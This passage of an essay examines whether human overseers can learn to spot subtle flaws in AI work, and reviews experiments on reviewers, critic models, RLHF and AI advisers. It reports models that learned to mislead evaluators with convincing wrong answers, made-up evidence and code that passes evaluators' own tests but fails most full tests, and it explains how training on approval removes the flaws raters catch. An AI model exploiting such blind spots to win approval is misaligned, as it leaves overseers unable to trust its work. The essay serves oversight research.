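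The deferred feedback was also less informative. Participants heard a high tone for each correct answer in the set of six, then a low tone for each wrong one, so they learned how many they had got right but not which. That may be enough to tell whether a simple rule works, but it makes a combination hard to learn. An overseer told only that two of last month's approvals caused trouble would have the same problem.

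People also tend to stay with simple rules when something else would work better. *Supervisory control of declarative and procedural responding* (Ashby, 2026) reviews evidence that virtually everyone uses a simple rule when there is no feedback, whatever the categories are. Even with feedback, people may not give up simple rules if the categories overlap heavily. In one pair of small experiments, the best possible strategy was 69% accurate and the best simple rule was 56% accurate. About seven of the ten participants kept using a simple rule, even though at least one of the experiments had 2,400 trials.

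The Czech readers who got no feedback behaved much like this, and kept trusting the passage that was easier to read. For overseers looking for subtle flaws, flawed and sound outputs would also look nearly alike.

The research on timing also suggests that long documents are bad material for training intuition. Even if overseers get the answer immediately after their verdict, it may come ten minutes after they read the faulty step. They could still learn signs they can put into words, as the editors who recognized machine-written articles evidently had. Intuition would be more likely to develop if they judged a single step of a proof or a short piece of code. However, the timing research used striped discs, so applying it to proofs and code is a large extrapolation.

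### How judging soundness differs from judging origin

The detection experiments gave people a fairly kind environment. Much of what made it kind would be missing for an overseer.

The most basic difference is that overseers may not have correct labels to learn from. Experimenters who ask a language model for an article know for certain that a machine wrote it. But when a system is more capable than its reviewers, there may be nobody who knows about a subtle flaw in its work. In all the models of learning that *The ubiquity of selective attention in the processing of feedback* surveys, people need to know the correct category in order to learn. Without labels, nobody can calculate an overseer's hit rate either, so a training course might fail without anyone finding out.

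Feedback based on wrong labels can be worse than no feedback. Suppose senior reviewers label 200 outputs for practice, 100 of which are flawed, and miss the flaws in 50. If an overseer correctly flagged all 100, the feedback would count 50 of those flags as false alarms. If the reviewers missed flaws at random, the useful signs of a flaw would still match the labels more often than other signs, and people could learn them slowly. But reviewers are more likely to miss the same subtle kinds of flaw each time, and the overseer would then learn to ignore those kinds.

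Overseers may also get labels for only some outputs. They may never learn whether work they rejected was sound, just as Hogarth's manager never sees the rejected applicants at work. A colleague who examines every rejected output with special suspicion will probably find fault with most of them. The overseer will then seem as accurate as the typhoid doctor.

AI systems' typical mistakes change from model to model, as do the signs of machine origin, so what people learn from feedback on either task can go out of date. An overseer who has learned that a model makes mistakes in long calculations will look in the wrong place once its successor does them correctly. But a step that doesn't follow from the one before is wrong whichever model wrote it, whereas the word "testament" is a sign of machine origin only as long as models overuse it. Overseers who learn to check the reasoning itself should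 therefore have less to relearn than those who rely on a model's habits.

Another difference is that signs of machine authorship don't necessarily show whether an output is sound. An overseer may read only outputs from one AI system, and the correct and flawed ones will then share the same stock phrases and tidy conclusions. Someone could score 100% on a test of identifying machine-generated text and still be unable to tell flawed outputs from correct ones (a d′ of zero).

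Some surface signs might still point to errors. For example, a model might write more vaguely when it has less information, and feedback could help people notice this. But a subtle flaw may leave no surface sign, and then people can find it only by redoing the reasoning. The retouched passport morphs, which practice didn't help people find, pose a similar problem.

Finally, the AI system's training can select for flaws that people miss. Developers often train language models by having people rate outputs, then making the model more likely to produce the kinds they rated highly. This tends to remove flaws that raters notice, because those lower the rating, but not flaws they miss. A missed flaw may even raise the rating if it makes the answer look more complete.

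A calculation shows how this affects overseers. Suppose an AI system's outputs include 50 with obvious flaws, of which people catch 80%, and 50 with subtle flaws, of which they catch 10%. Overall, people catch 45%. If training removes every kind of output that people caught, 10 obvious flaws and 45 subtle ones remain. With the same skill, people now catch only 23% of the flaws. After another round of training, they catch 13%. Fewer than half of the original flaws are left, but the share that people catch has fallen by more than two-thirds.

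Real training might also remove some subtle flaws that share a cause with the obvious ones, or it might make flaws harder to see. Selection can happen in detection experiments too. Jakesch's team picked AI profiles to fit people's false beliefs about human writing. But most detection experiments used generators that developers hadn't trained against the study's judges. Overseers whose verdicts feed back into training would help remove the signs they had learned to look for.

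### Where labels could come from

Trainers could take work they believe to be sound, insert an error and ask overseers to find it. They could give feedback within a second and choose how many flawed items to include.

Planted flaws teach people to see the kinds of error that trainers can think of. They may also teach people to look for signs of editing. If someone changes one line of a finished proof, the later lines will no longer fit it, and an overseer can find the error by looking for the mismatch, much as people do with edited photographs. When an AI system makes its own mistake, it usually builds the rest of the work on it, so there may be no mismatch to find. A better exercise would insert the error early and have the system continue from there. The items labelled "sound" would still be a weak point, because the original work may contain flaws that the trainers missed.

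Software can supply labels for some work. A proof checker verifies every step of a proof written in a formal language, and programmers test code by running it on inputs for which they know the right result. These labels come quickly and don't depend on anyone understanding the work. An overseer could judge an informal proof, then learn whether the checker accepted it once someone had translated it into the formal language.

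This would teach people to notice invalid steps and code that fails, but not to notice that a valid proof proves something slightly different from what the client wanted, or that nobody tested the code on the inputs that matter. Passing a test shows only that the program handled the inputs it was tested on, though failing one usually means that something is wrong. There is also little reason to train people to check work that software can check completely. The training would be most useful if the skill carried over to work that no software can check.

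Delayed outcomes cover much more. A forecast turns out right or wrong, a drug works or doesn't, and a program crashes after a year in use. Overseers could learn about problems that matter in practice from such results, which reveal flaws that neither the trainers nor a checker had in mind. But the results arrive slowly, it is often unclear what caused a failure, and a bad plan can succeed by luck. Kahneman and Klein blame feedback that is "delayed, sparse, and ambiguous" for much of the overconfidence in professions such as finance and psychotherapy.

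Trainers could shorten the delay by saving outputs until the results are known, then using them as practice items with immediate feedback. Where the stakes are low, they could also carry out a random sample of rejected proposals to find out how many were sound. But the saved outputs would always come from older models, so their lessons might be out of date.

### What a low flaw rate does to alarms

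Overseers would also have to deal with flaws that are rare. The share of alarms that are real depends on the base rate b, the hit rate H and the false-alarm rate F:

share of real alarms = bH ÷ [bH + (1 − b)F]

Suppose 2% of a system's outputs are flawed, or 200 in 10,000. The table compares an overseer with a 64% hit rate and a 35% false-alarm rate to one with a 99% hit rate and a 1% false-alarm rate. The middle column shows the weaker overseer with the same ability to tell flawed outputs from sound ones, but much more reluctant to raise an alarm. These rates are invented for illustration.

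| | Weaker overseer | Weaker overseer, strict criterion | Stronger overseer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hit rate / false-alarm rate | 64% / 35% | 6% / 1% | 99% / 1% |
| d′ | 0.74 | 0.74 | 4.65 |
| Flawed outputs flagged | 128 | 11 | 198 |
| Sound outputs flagged | 3,430 | 98 | 98 |
| Share of alarms that are real | 3.6% | 10% | 67% |
| Flaws among accepted outputs | 1.1% | 1.9% | 0.02% |

The weaker overseer is about as sensitive as the super-recognizers were after Gray's face training, yet fewer than 4% of its alarms point to real flaws. A stricter criterion doesn't solve the problem, because the overseer then misses nearly all the flaws. Even the stronger overseer is wrong about one alarm in three. The five editors' majority vote matched the stronger overseer's skill on magazine articles, but that was a group result on a task with clear signs.

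The weaker overseer is still somewhat useful. Accepting only the outputs it doesn't flag would cut the flaw rate from 2% to 1.1%, but it would also hold back 36% of the work. That might be worthwhile if a proof checker could then examine the flagged outputs quickly, but not if each one needed a day of an expert's time.

Rare flaws also slow down learning. At this rate, one output in 50 would be flawed, so an overseer who approved everything would be right 98% of the time, while the weaker overseer in the table would be right only 65% of the time. Feedback from ordinary work would therefore encourage people to stop raising alarms. A practice set in which half the items are flawed avoids this, but trainers would have to tell people the real base rate before they went back to work. Otherwise, people would raise far too many alarms.

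In a similar case, loan officers find defaults hard to predict because few loans default, and Kahneman and Klein recommend leaving the decision to an algorithm under human supervision. Overseers who did the same would still need labels, because a statistical algorithm like this requires a reliable measure of the outcome and many similar past cases. It also goes out of date if conditions change. It is also difficult to supervise, because people become more passive and less watchful when an algorithm is in charge.

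### How much to hope for

People can often recognize a good answer they could not have found, which gives some hope for oversight. Kahneman and Klein mention that weaker grandmasters could see why a star player's move was right once someone led them through it. They also cite a puzzle that asks which word goes with "dive", "light" and "rocket". Few people find the answer quickly, but everyone accepts "sky" when they hear it. An overseer may similarly be able to follow work they could not produce.

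The neonatal nurses show that people can also learn signs that no textbook contains, as long as they eventually find out whether they were right. Trainers could give overseers far more practice than any nurse gets, with thousands of planted or machine-checked flaws and an answer after each one. If a stronger system's mistakes leave even faint traces, overseers could learn to notice them this way. They might not need to match the system's ability, just as a nurse can recognize an infection without understanding its biochemistry.

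But recognizing a right answer is easier than rejecting a wrong one that looks right. Kahneman and Klein give the example of a bat and a ball that cost $1.10 together, where the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people immediately think the ball costs ten cents. The right answer is five cents, which takes only a moment to check, yet about half of the students at top American universities got it wrong. A flaw that survives training on human approval is likely to look right in the same way, and it may take much longer to check.

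A sceptic could add that these difficulties reinforce each other. The flaws that most need an overseer's attention have no labels, so practice has to use other flaws. An AI system's training may also remove whatever signs its overseers learn to use, whereas an infection doesn't change in response to what nurses notice. Practice would still make the overseers more confident, so a course that improved every test score could do harm if employers then trusted them with decisions they would never have left to an untrained person.

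The sceptical view seems stronger for flaws that nobody can label, even afterwards, because no theory of learning explains how people could acquire a skill without any information about when they are right. The hopeful view is more plausible for mistakes that people could confirm with enough time or the right software. Flaws that are unknown now but will be discovered later fall between these cases, and whether training helps with them depends on whether they share signs with the flaws people practised on. Researchers could test this by recording trained and untrained overseers' verdicts on a large set of current outputs, then scoring those verdicts as new flaws are discovered over the following years.

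## Experiments with people judging flawed work by AI systems

Several research groups have put people in a role close to an overseer's by asking them to find flaws in AI systems' work or decide whether to accept an AI's answer. The earliest of these experiments tested tools for reviewers. Some recent ones test whether people can learn to tell when an AI is wrong.

### Reviewers with and without a critic model

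In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) asked paid reviewers to list everything wrong with short summaries of stories and articles. A language model had written some of the summaries and people had written the rest, sometimes deliberately including a flaw that was hard to spot. Reviewers had no time limit, and for part of the work they also saw up to eight critiques from a model, which they could copy, edit or ignore.

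Reviewers found the hidden flaws 27% of the time without help and 45% of the time with the critiques. Each figure has a standard error of five percentage points, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. But even with the critiques and as much time as they wanted, reviewers missed more than half of the flaws.

The critiques seem to have reduced reviewers' precision only slightly. The people who wrote the misleading summaries considered 73% of the unaided reviewers' points valid, and 71% of the aided reviewers' points. But aided reviewers raised more points, so invalid points rose from about 0.23 to 0.39 per summary. Every summary in this check contained a flaw, so the results don't measure how often reviewers would call a sound summary flawed.

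Two years later, OpenAI researchers tried the same approach on computer code. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained a version of GPT-4, called CriticGPT, to point out errors in programs that ChatGPT had written. The human reviewers were contractors who also worked on ChatGPT's training data. They had a median of five years of Python experience, took about 50 minutes per program and could run the code.

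Some of the programs contained subtle bugs that contractors had inserted. The others contained ChatGPT's own errors, which an earlier reviewer had noticed. The inserted bugs were harder to find and more serious, which is unsurprising because someone had already caught all the natural ones. Neither set included natural errors that every reviewer had missed, which are the bugs that matter most for oversight.

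CriticGPT caught many more of the inserted bugs than the contractors did. McAleese and colleagues attributed this mainly to the contractors' short reviews, and secondarily to gaps in their knowledge and the difficulty of the bugs. For the natural bugs, other contractors compared critiques without knowing who had written them, and preferred those from reviewers with CriticGPT's help to those from unaided reviewers 60.4% of the time. CriticGPT alone did about as well, at 62.8%, but it reported more imaginary bugs than people did. Reviewers who used it reported fewer imaginary bugs than CriticGPT alone but more than unaided reviewers, so its help probably led them to report more false bugs as well as more real ones.

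CriticGPT also found problems in ChatGPT answers that a first contractor had rated "flawless". Second contractors who saw its critique of such an answer agreed 24% of the time that the answer had a problem serious enough to lower its rating substantially. Without critiques, second contractors gave similarly poor ratings only 6% of the time. The comparison somewhat overstates CriticGPT's benefit, because the 24% seems to cover only answers in which CriticGPT had reported a problem.

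Neither experiment compared trained reviewers with untrained ones, or built into the task any feedback on whether their judgments were right. The reviewers of summaries came from the same pool as the people whose critiques had trained the model, so they were not beginners. More experienced contractors checked a sample of the ratings of CriticGPT's critiques, but only as quality control. The results show how many flaws experienced people miss, but not how many they would miss after practice.

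### After an AI system has trained on human approval

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training a model on people's approval makes its errors harder to notice, even when nobody instructs it to deceive.

The researchers used small models, one to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs. They rewarded the question-answering model using software that imitated human ratings, trying one version based on ratings of similar answers and another based on the general preferences of chatbot users. For the programming model, they first watched evaluators work, who usually wrote two or three simple tests. They then rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests for each problem.

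The evaluators judged outputs from before and after this training without knowing which was which. Thirty-five people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, judged the answers to the questions. They had three minutes per answer and could consult the passage. Ten students with Python experience judged the programs. They had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests.

| | Questions, ratings of similar answers | Questions, general preferences | Programs |
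|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs that evaluators did not approve, before → after | 59% → 35% | 53% → 30% | 70% → 52% |
| Mistaken verdicts on all outputs, before → after | 43% → 59% | 41% → 48% | 31% → 46% |

The models' work had barely become more accurate, but evaluators caught far fewer of its errors. In the first experiment, their judgments were less accurate than chance.

The evaluators had become worse at telling correct outputs from wrong ones, not simply more trusting. More trusting evaluators would have approved more of the correct outputs too. Assuming that the models' accuracy stayed the same, the published figures imply that approval of correct outputs hardly changed in two of the experiments and fell in the other.

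The evaluators did not put in less effort either. They used the full three minutes for the questions both before and after the model's training, and after it they spent slightly longer on the programs (558 seconds instead of 540) and wrote slightly more tests. But the model's outputs had changed. Wrong answers now came with more consistent arguments and more convincing evidence, some of it made up. Programs were harder to read and contained fewer of the common errors that evaluators looked for first. One program passed all four of an evaluator's tests, and the evaluator was certain it was correct, but it passed only 27% of the full set of tests for that problem.

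When Wen and colleagues instead rewarded the models for being correct, evaluators accepted far fewer wrong outputs. Since the training method was otherwise the same, this supports their explanation that rewarding imperfect approval was the cause.

The evaluators judged ten outputs in a training phase, which the researchers used to familiarize them with the software and to drop those who always agreed with the model or were careless. The researchers kept 35 of 45 people for the questions and ten of 20 for the programs. Evaluators earned more for correct verdicts, but the published procedure doesn't include telling them after each verdict whether it was right.

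It is hard to say how much of the damage practice could undo. Evaluators could not read a passage of nearly 4,000 words in three minutes, so they had to rely heavily on the model's argument. Other people had established the right answers by reading without a time limit, which shows that humans can find these flaws, and more time might have helped the evaluators more than training. The models were also tiny by current standards, so the exact percentages mean little for present systems. The direction of the effect is more worrying, since even these weak models became harder to judge.

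### Feedback on an AI adviser's answers

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing what overseers could learn from feedback. In the first experiment, 123 psychology students answered 30 two-choice questions on subjects such as physics and probability, and got about half right. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, GPT-4.5, and could change their answers. After each conversation, they learned the correct answer.

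The researchers told the adviser, GPT-4.5, which answer to argue for. On the first four questions, the adviser was always right for one group, right half the time for a second, and always wrong for a third. On the fifth, it always disagreed with the student and was right for about half of each group. The table shows how often students ended up with the adviser's answer when it contradicted their own.

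| Adviser's record | First question | Fourth question | Final question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 80% | 95% | 95% |
| Right half the time | 77% | 54% | 80% |
| Always wrong | 56% | 35% | 61% |

Students evidently learned something about their adviser from only four rounds of feedback. The final figures are higher partly because the researchers chose a question each student had felt unsure about. Even so, most students followed an adviser that had been wrong every time.

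The students did not learn to tell good advice from bad. On the final question, 82% of those whose adviser argued for a false answer ended up agreeing with it, compared with 76% of those whose adviser argued for the true one. If rejecting false advice is a hit and rejecting true advice is a false alarm, d′ was about −0.2, which is no different from guessing. The students' accuracy on that question was 51% before the conversation and 47% after.

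On the first question, before the adviser had any record, students had accepted true advice 81% of the time and false advice 61% of the time. The difference wasn't quite significant (p = 0.08), but it would mean a d′ of about 0.6. The students had felt confident on those questions. Across all four experiments, Jones and colleagues found that people accepted true advice more often than false advice only when they were already very sure of their own answer. People seem to need some knowledge of their own to notice that an argument is false.

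When people in these experiments got feedback showing the correct answers, they followed helpful advisers 67% of the time and unhelpful ones 21% of the time. When the researchers withheld the correct answers, people followed helpful advisers 38% of the time and unhelpful ones 48% of the time. They could still notice when an adviser disagreed with them on questions they felt sure about, and they still heard its arguments for false answers, but this was evidently not enough for them to tell which advisers were unhelpful.

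An overseer would gain little from this kind of learning, because nobody would deploy a system that was always wrong. The result for the adviser that was right half the time is more relevant. On the final question, about 87% of the students given true advice accepted it, as did 71% of those given false advice, but with only 44 students in total the gap could easily be due to chance. Trust also started high and fell only when people saw errors, and an overseer of a mostly reliable system would see few.

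*Learning to Trust* (2026) reports a more hopeful result. People judged whether an AI's answers were right after seeing how confident the AI was in each one. Their sensitivity, or ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, rose over the session, which is the improvement an overseer needs. It rose in all four versions of the task, including one in which the AI's confidence was misleadingly higher for wrong answers.

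The results of the two experiments probably differ because of what people had to learn. An adviser's track record is the same for every answer, so people can't use it to tell which answers are wrong. A confidence score varies from answer to answer, and people can learn what it means, even if it means the opposite of what they expected.

### Lessons, warnings and planted errors

Lessons on AI's mistakes, like lessons on synthetic faces, can make people more suspicious without making them better at telling good from bad. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), which discusses how to test people's use of AI at work, recommends including true but surprising statements alongside the errors to distinguish skill from suspicion.

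*Warning people about the risk of AI error* describes a task in which people classified images of tissue samples, first with an AI's recommendations and then without them. The AI was always wrong about one type of sample. People tended to repeat its mistake in the second part, though less so if they had been warned about AI errors. This means an unreliable system can affect people's judgement even after they stop using it. But the main measure was how often people misclassified the samples on which the AI was wrong, so they could have scored well by ignoring the AI altogether.

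*Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) tested a workshop on using language models for a science task. Students could accept or replace suggested prompts, some of which were too vague. Those who had attended the workshop accepted 51.5% of the vague prompts, while the control group accepted 79.2%. After accepting a vague prompt, workshop students asked a follow-up question 59.2% of the time, compared with 27.9% for the control group.

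The evidence that the workshop improved students' judgement of the answers is harder to interpret. Both groups judged the AI's answers more accurately when the prompt had been clear. The difference between clear and vague prompts was larger in the workshop group, which the paper interprets as a sign that this group's judgements were more accurate. But the difference could be larger because these students did better with clear prompts or because they did worse with vague ones. It also doesn't show whether they caught more wrong answers or rejected fewer right ones.

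*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) used a better mixture of flawed and sound work. Participants reviewed plans and drafts that an AI had written for five projects, three of which contained errors planted by the researchers. The experiment compared ways of making people stop and think before accepting the AI's work. It counted unnecessary corrections as well as missed errors, so a method that only made people more suspicious would not appear to improve their judgement. Participants were generally less accurate on the projects with errors than on the sound ones, which suggests that they leaned towards accepting the AI's work.

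Planted errors could also serve as practice. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, a medical review, recommends that doctors train on simulated cases in which the AI's advice is deliberately wrong. It also suggests that they assess each patient before seeing the advice, and pause when the advice conflicts with their bedside findings. These proposals are sensible, but they are not evidence that the practice works. A doctor who trained only on wrong advice might learn to overrule the AI too often.

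That mistake can greatly reduce accuracy when the AI is good. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025), people tried to distinguish lies from true statements with help from a model that was 90% accurate. They were right 76% of the time, 14 percentage points less than if they had always followed the model. Participants with a much less accurate model scored 57% and did not significantly improve on the model either. A meta-analysis cited in the paper found that people and AI tend to do better together when people are better at the task, and worse than the AI alone when the AI is better. An overseer of a more capable system would usually be in the second situation.

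### What experienced people notice

Medical studies partly support the idea that practice at a job teaches people to spot an AI's mistakes in that job, which should make experts hard to mislead. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms. The radiologists believed that a new AI product was suggesting a rating for each one. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

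Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the system's suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. Experience made a large difference when the suggestion was wrong, but even the most experienced group got more than half of those mammograms wrong. These radiologists had learned from years of practice with mammograms, and the ten correct suggestions gave them a reason to trust this system.

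*The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* found smaller differences between radiographers and students who used an AI to interpret X-rays. When the AI was wrong, accuracy fell by 4.3% among the radiographers and 9.6% among the students. The radiographers also trusted the AI less in general, which could explain some of their advantage, although they may also have recognized more of the errors.

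Experts had less of an advantage in *AI Knows Best?* (2025), which compared tutors with online workers on decisions about teaching. When participants saw only the AI's verdict and it was wrong, the tutors were wrong 66% of the time and the online workers 75.5%. When participants saw the AI's reasoning without other aids, the two groups did not differ significantly. Good reasoning may have made the wrong suggestions harder for tutors to resist, but the lack of a significant difference doesn't establish that.

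Knowing a subject may also differ from knowing when to use an AI. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), teams answered questions with AI help, and the best teams at answering were not the best at using the help. One strong team ignored too much good advice, while a weak one accepted too much bad advice. Overall, teams were misled on only 1.7% of the questions they had initially got right, but this rose above 10% when two AIs gave the same wrong answer. An overseer who asks a second AI system for confirmation could be misled in the same way.

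Experts can notice more in a whole piece of work than in a single answer. Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, had its staff grade models on tasks from their own jobs. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes the first round, which included graphic design and planning research projects. Staff applied the standards they expect of human work, and the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%.

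In a second round in November 2026, which Hong describes in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, none of six models met the standard for an employee on any task. The two newest models roughly tied on Epoch's index of benchmark results, but the staff graded GPT-6.2 Astra at 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2. On research tasks, the graders noticed that models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble picking out the most important findings.

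Benchmark scores had shown none of this, so experts can still see faults that automated tests miss, even in the work of the strongest public models. The graders weren't trained for this, but presumably learned what good work looks like by doing it and having colleagues criticize it, much as the editors in the text experiments learned from machine-written drafts. The grades have no independent answer key, so they can't be used to calculate the graders' hit or false-alarm rates or to tell how many flaws the graders missed.

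### Training the overseer or providing a tool

None of these experiments gave one group practice with feedback and another group a tool, and then tested both on the same flawed outputs. Comparing separate experiments is risky because the tasks differ so much. For both tools and lessons, it helps to ask whether they made people better at telling correct outputs from incorrect ones or only changed how often people agreed with the AI.

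In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), extra information about an AI's advice made people readier to follow it but no better at noticing when it was wrong. The AI drew on more than one kind of data. Some participants saw only its overall advice, while others also saw separate advice based on each kind of data, explanations, or both. The share of cases in which people rightly followed or rightly overruled the AI rose from 61.8% with only the overall advice to 66.9% with both additions. It rose because people followed the AI more often, and the AI was right 75% of the time.

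Based on the published totals, people overruled about 39% of the wrong advice and 28% of the correct advice across the experiment, which gives an estimated d′ of about 0.3 for telling the two apart. Someone who always followed the AI would have been right in 75% of cases, more than any of the four groups. The five-point rise is therefore misleading as a measure of oversight.

Other tools gave people new information about individual answers. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), 110 people answered questions, saw an AI's answer and its confidence, and answered again. The AI was right 66% of the time in every version, but its confidence scores ranged from useless to almost perfect at predicting whether it was right. People's final accuracy was 67% with useless scores and 78% with the best ones. Since the AI's accuracy stayed the same, people must have used the scores to decide when to follow its answers.

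*Catch Me if You Search* (2025) found that web search results also helped people notice false statements by a language model. The search results lowered people's opinion of the model too. The paper presents this as a dilemma for developers, but an overseer benefits from having a lower opinion of an unreliable system.

Good confidence scores added 11 points to accuracy, whereas the students' four rounds of feedback changed which adviser they trusted but did not improve their accuracy on the last question. This is not a fair test of training, because four answers are very few and the students had no dependable sign to learn. The participants in *Learning to Trust* had such a sign, and they improved with practice. Training and tools may therefore depend on each other, since a confidence score is more useful to someone who has learned how to read it.

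An overseer who uses a critic model must also check its critiques. The contractors who worked with CriticGPT often deleted its comments, and their critiques contained fewer imaginary bugs than CriticGPT's own. Practice at judging critiques might be easier to arrange than practice at finding flaws, because a critique identifies a suspected flaw. Reviewers would still need to guard against missing the same flaws as the critic. The models that Epoch tested preferred their own output to better human work, a bias that would make them worse critics of similar systems.

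The critic's critiques also made no significant difference to contractors' accuracy on difficult programming problems. McAleese and colleagues gave contractors pairs of solutions, only one of which worked, and 20 minutes to pick the working one without running the code. The researchers had sampled many attempts from ChatGPT to get working solutions, but the critic got only one attempt at each critique, and it usually couldn't find the bugs.
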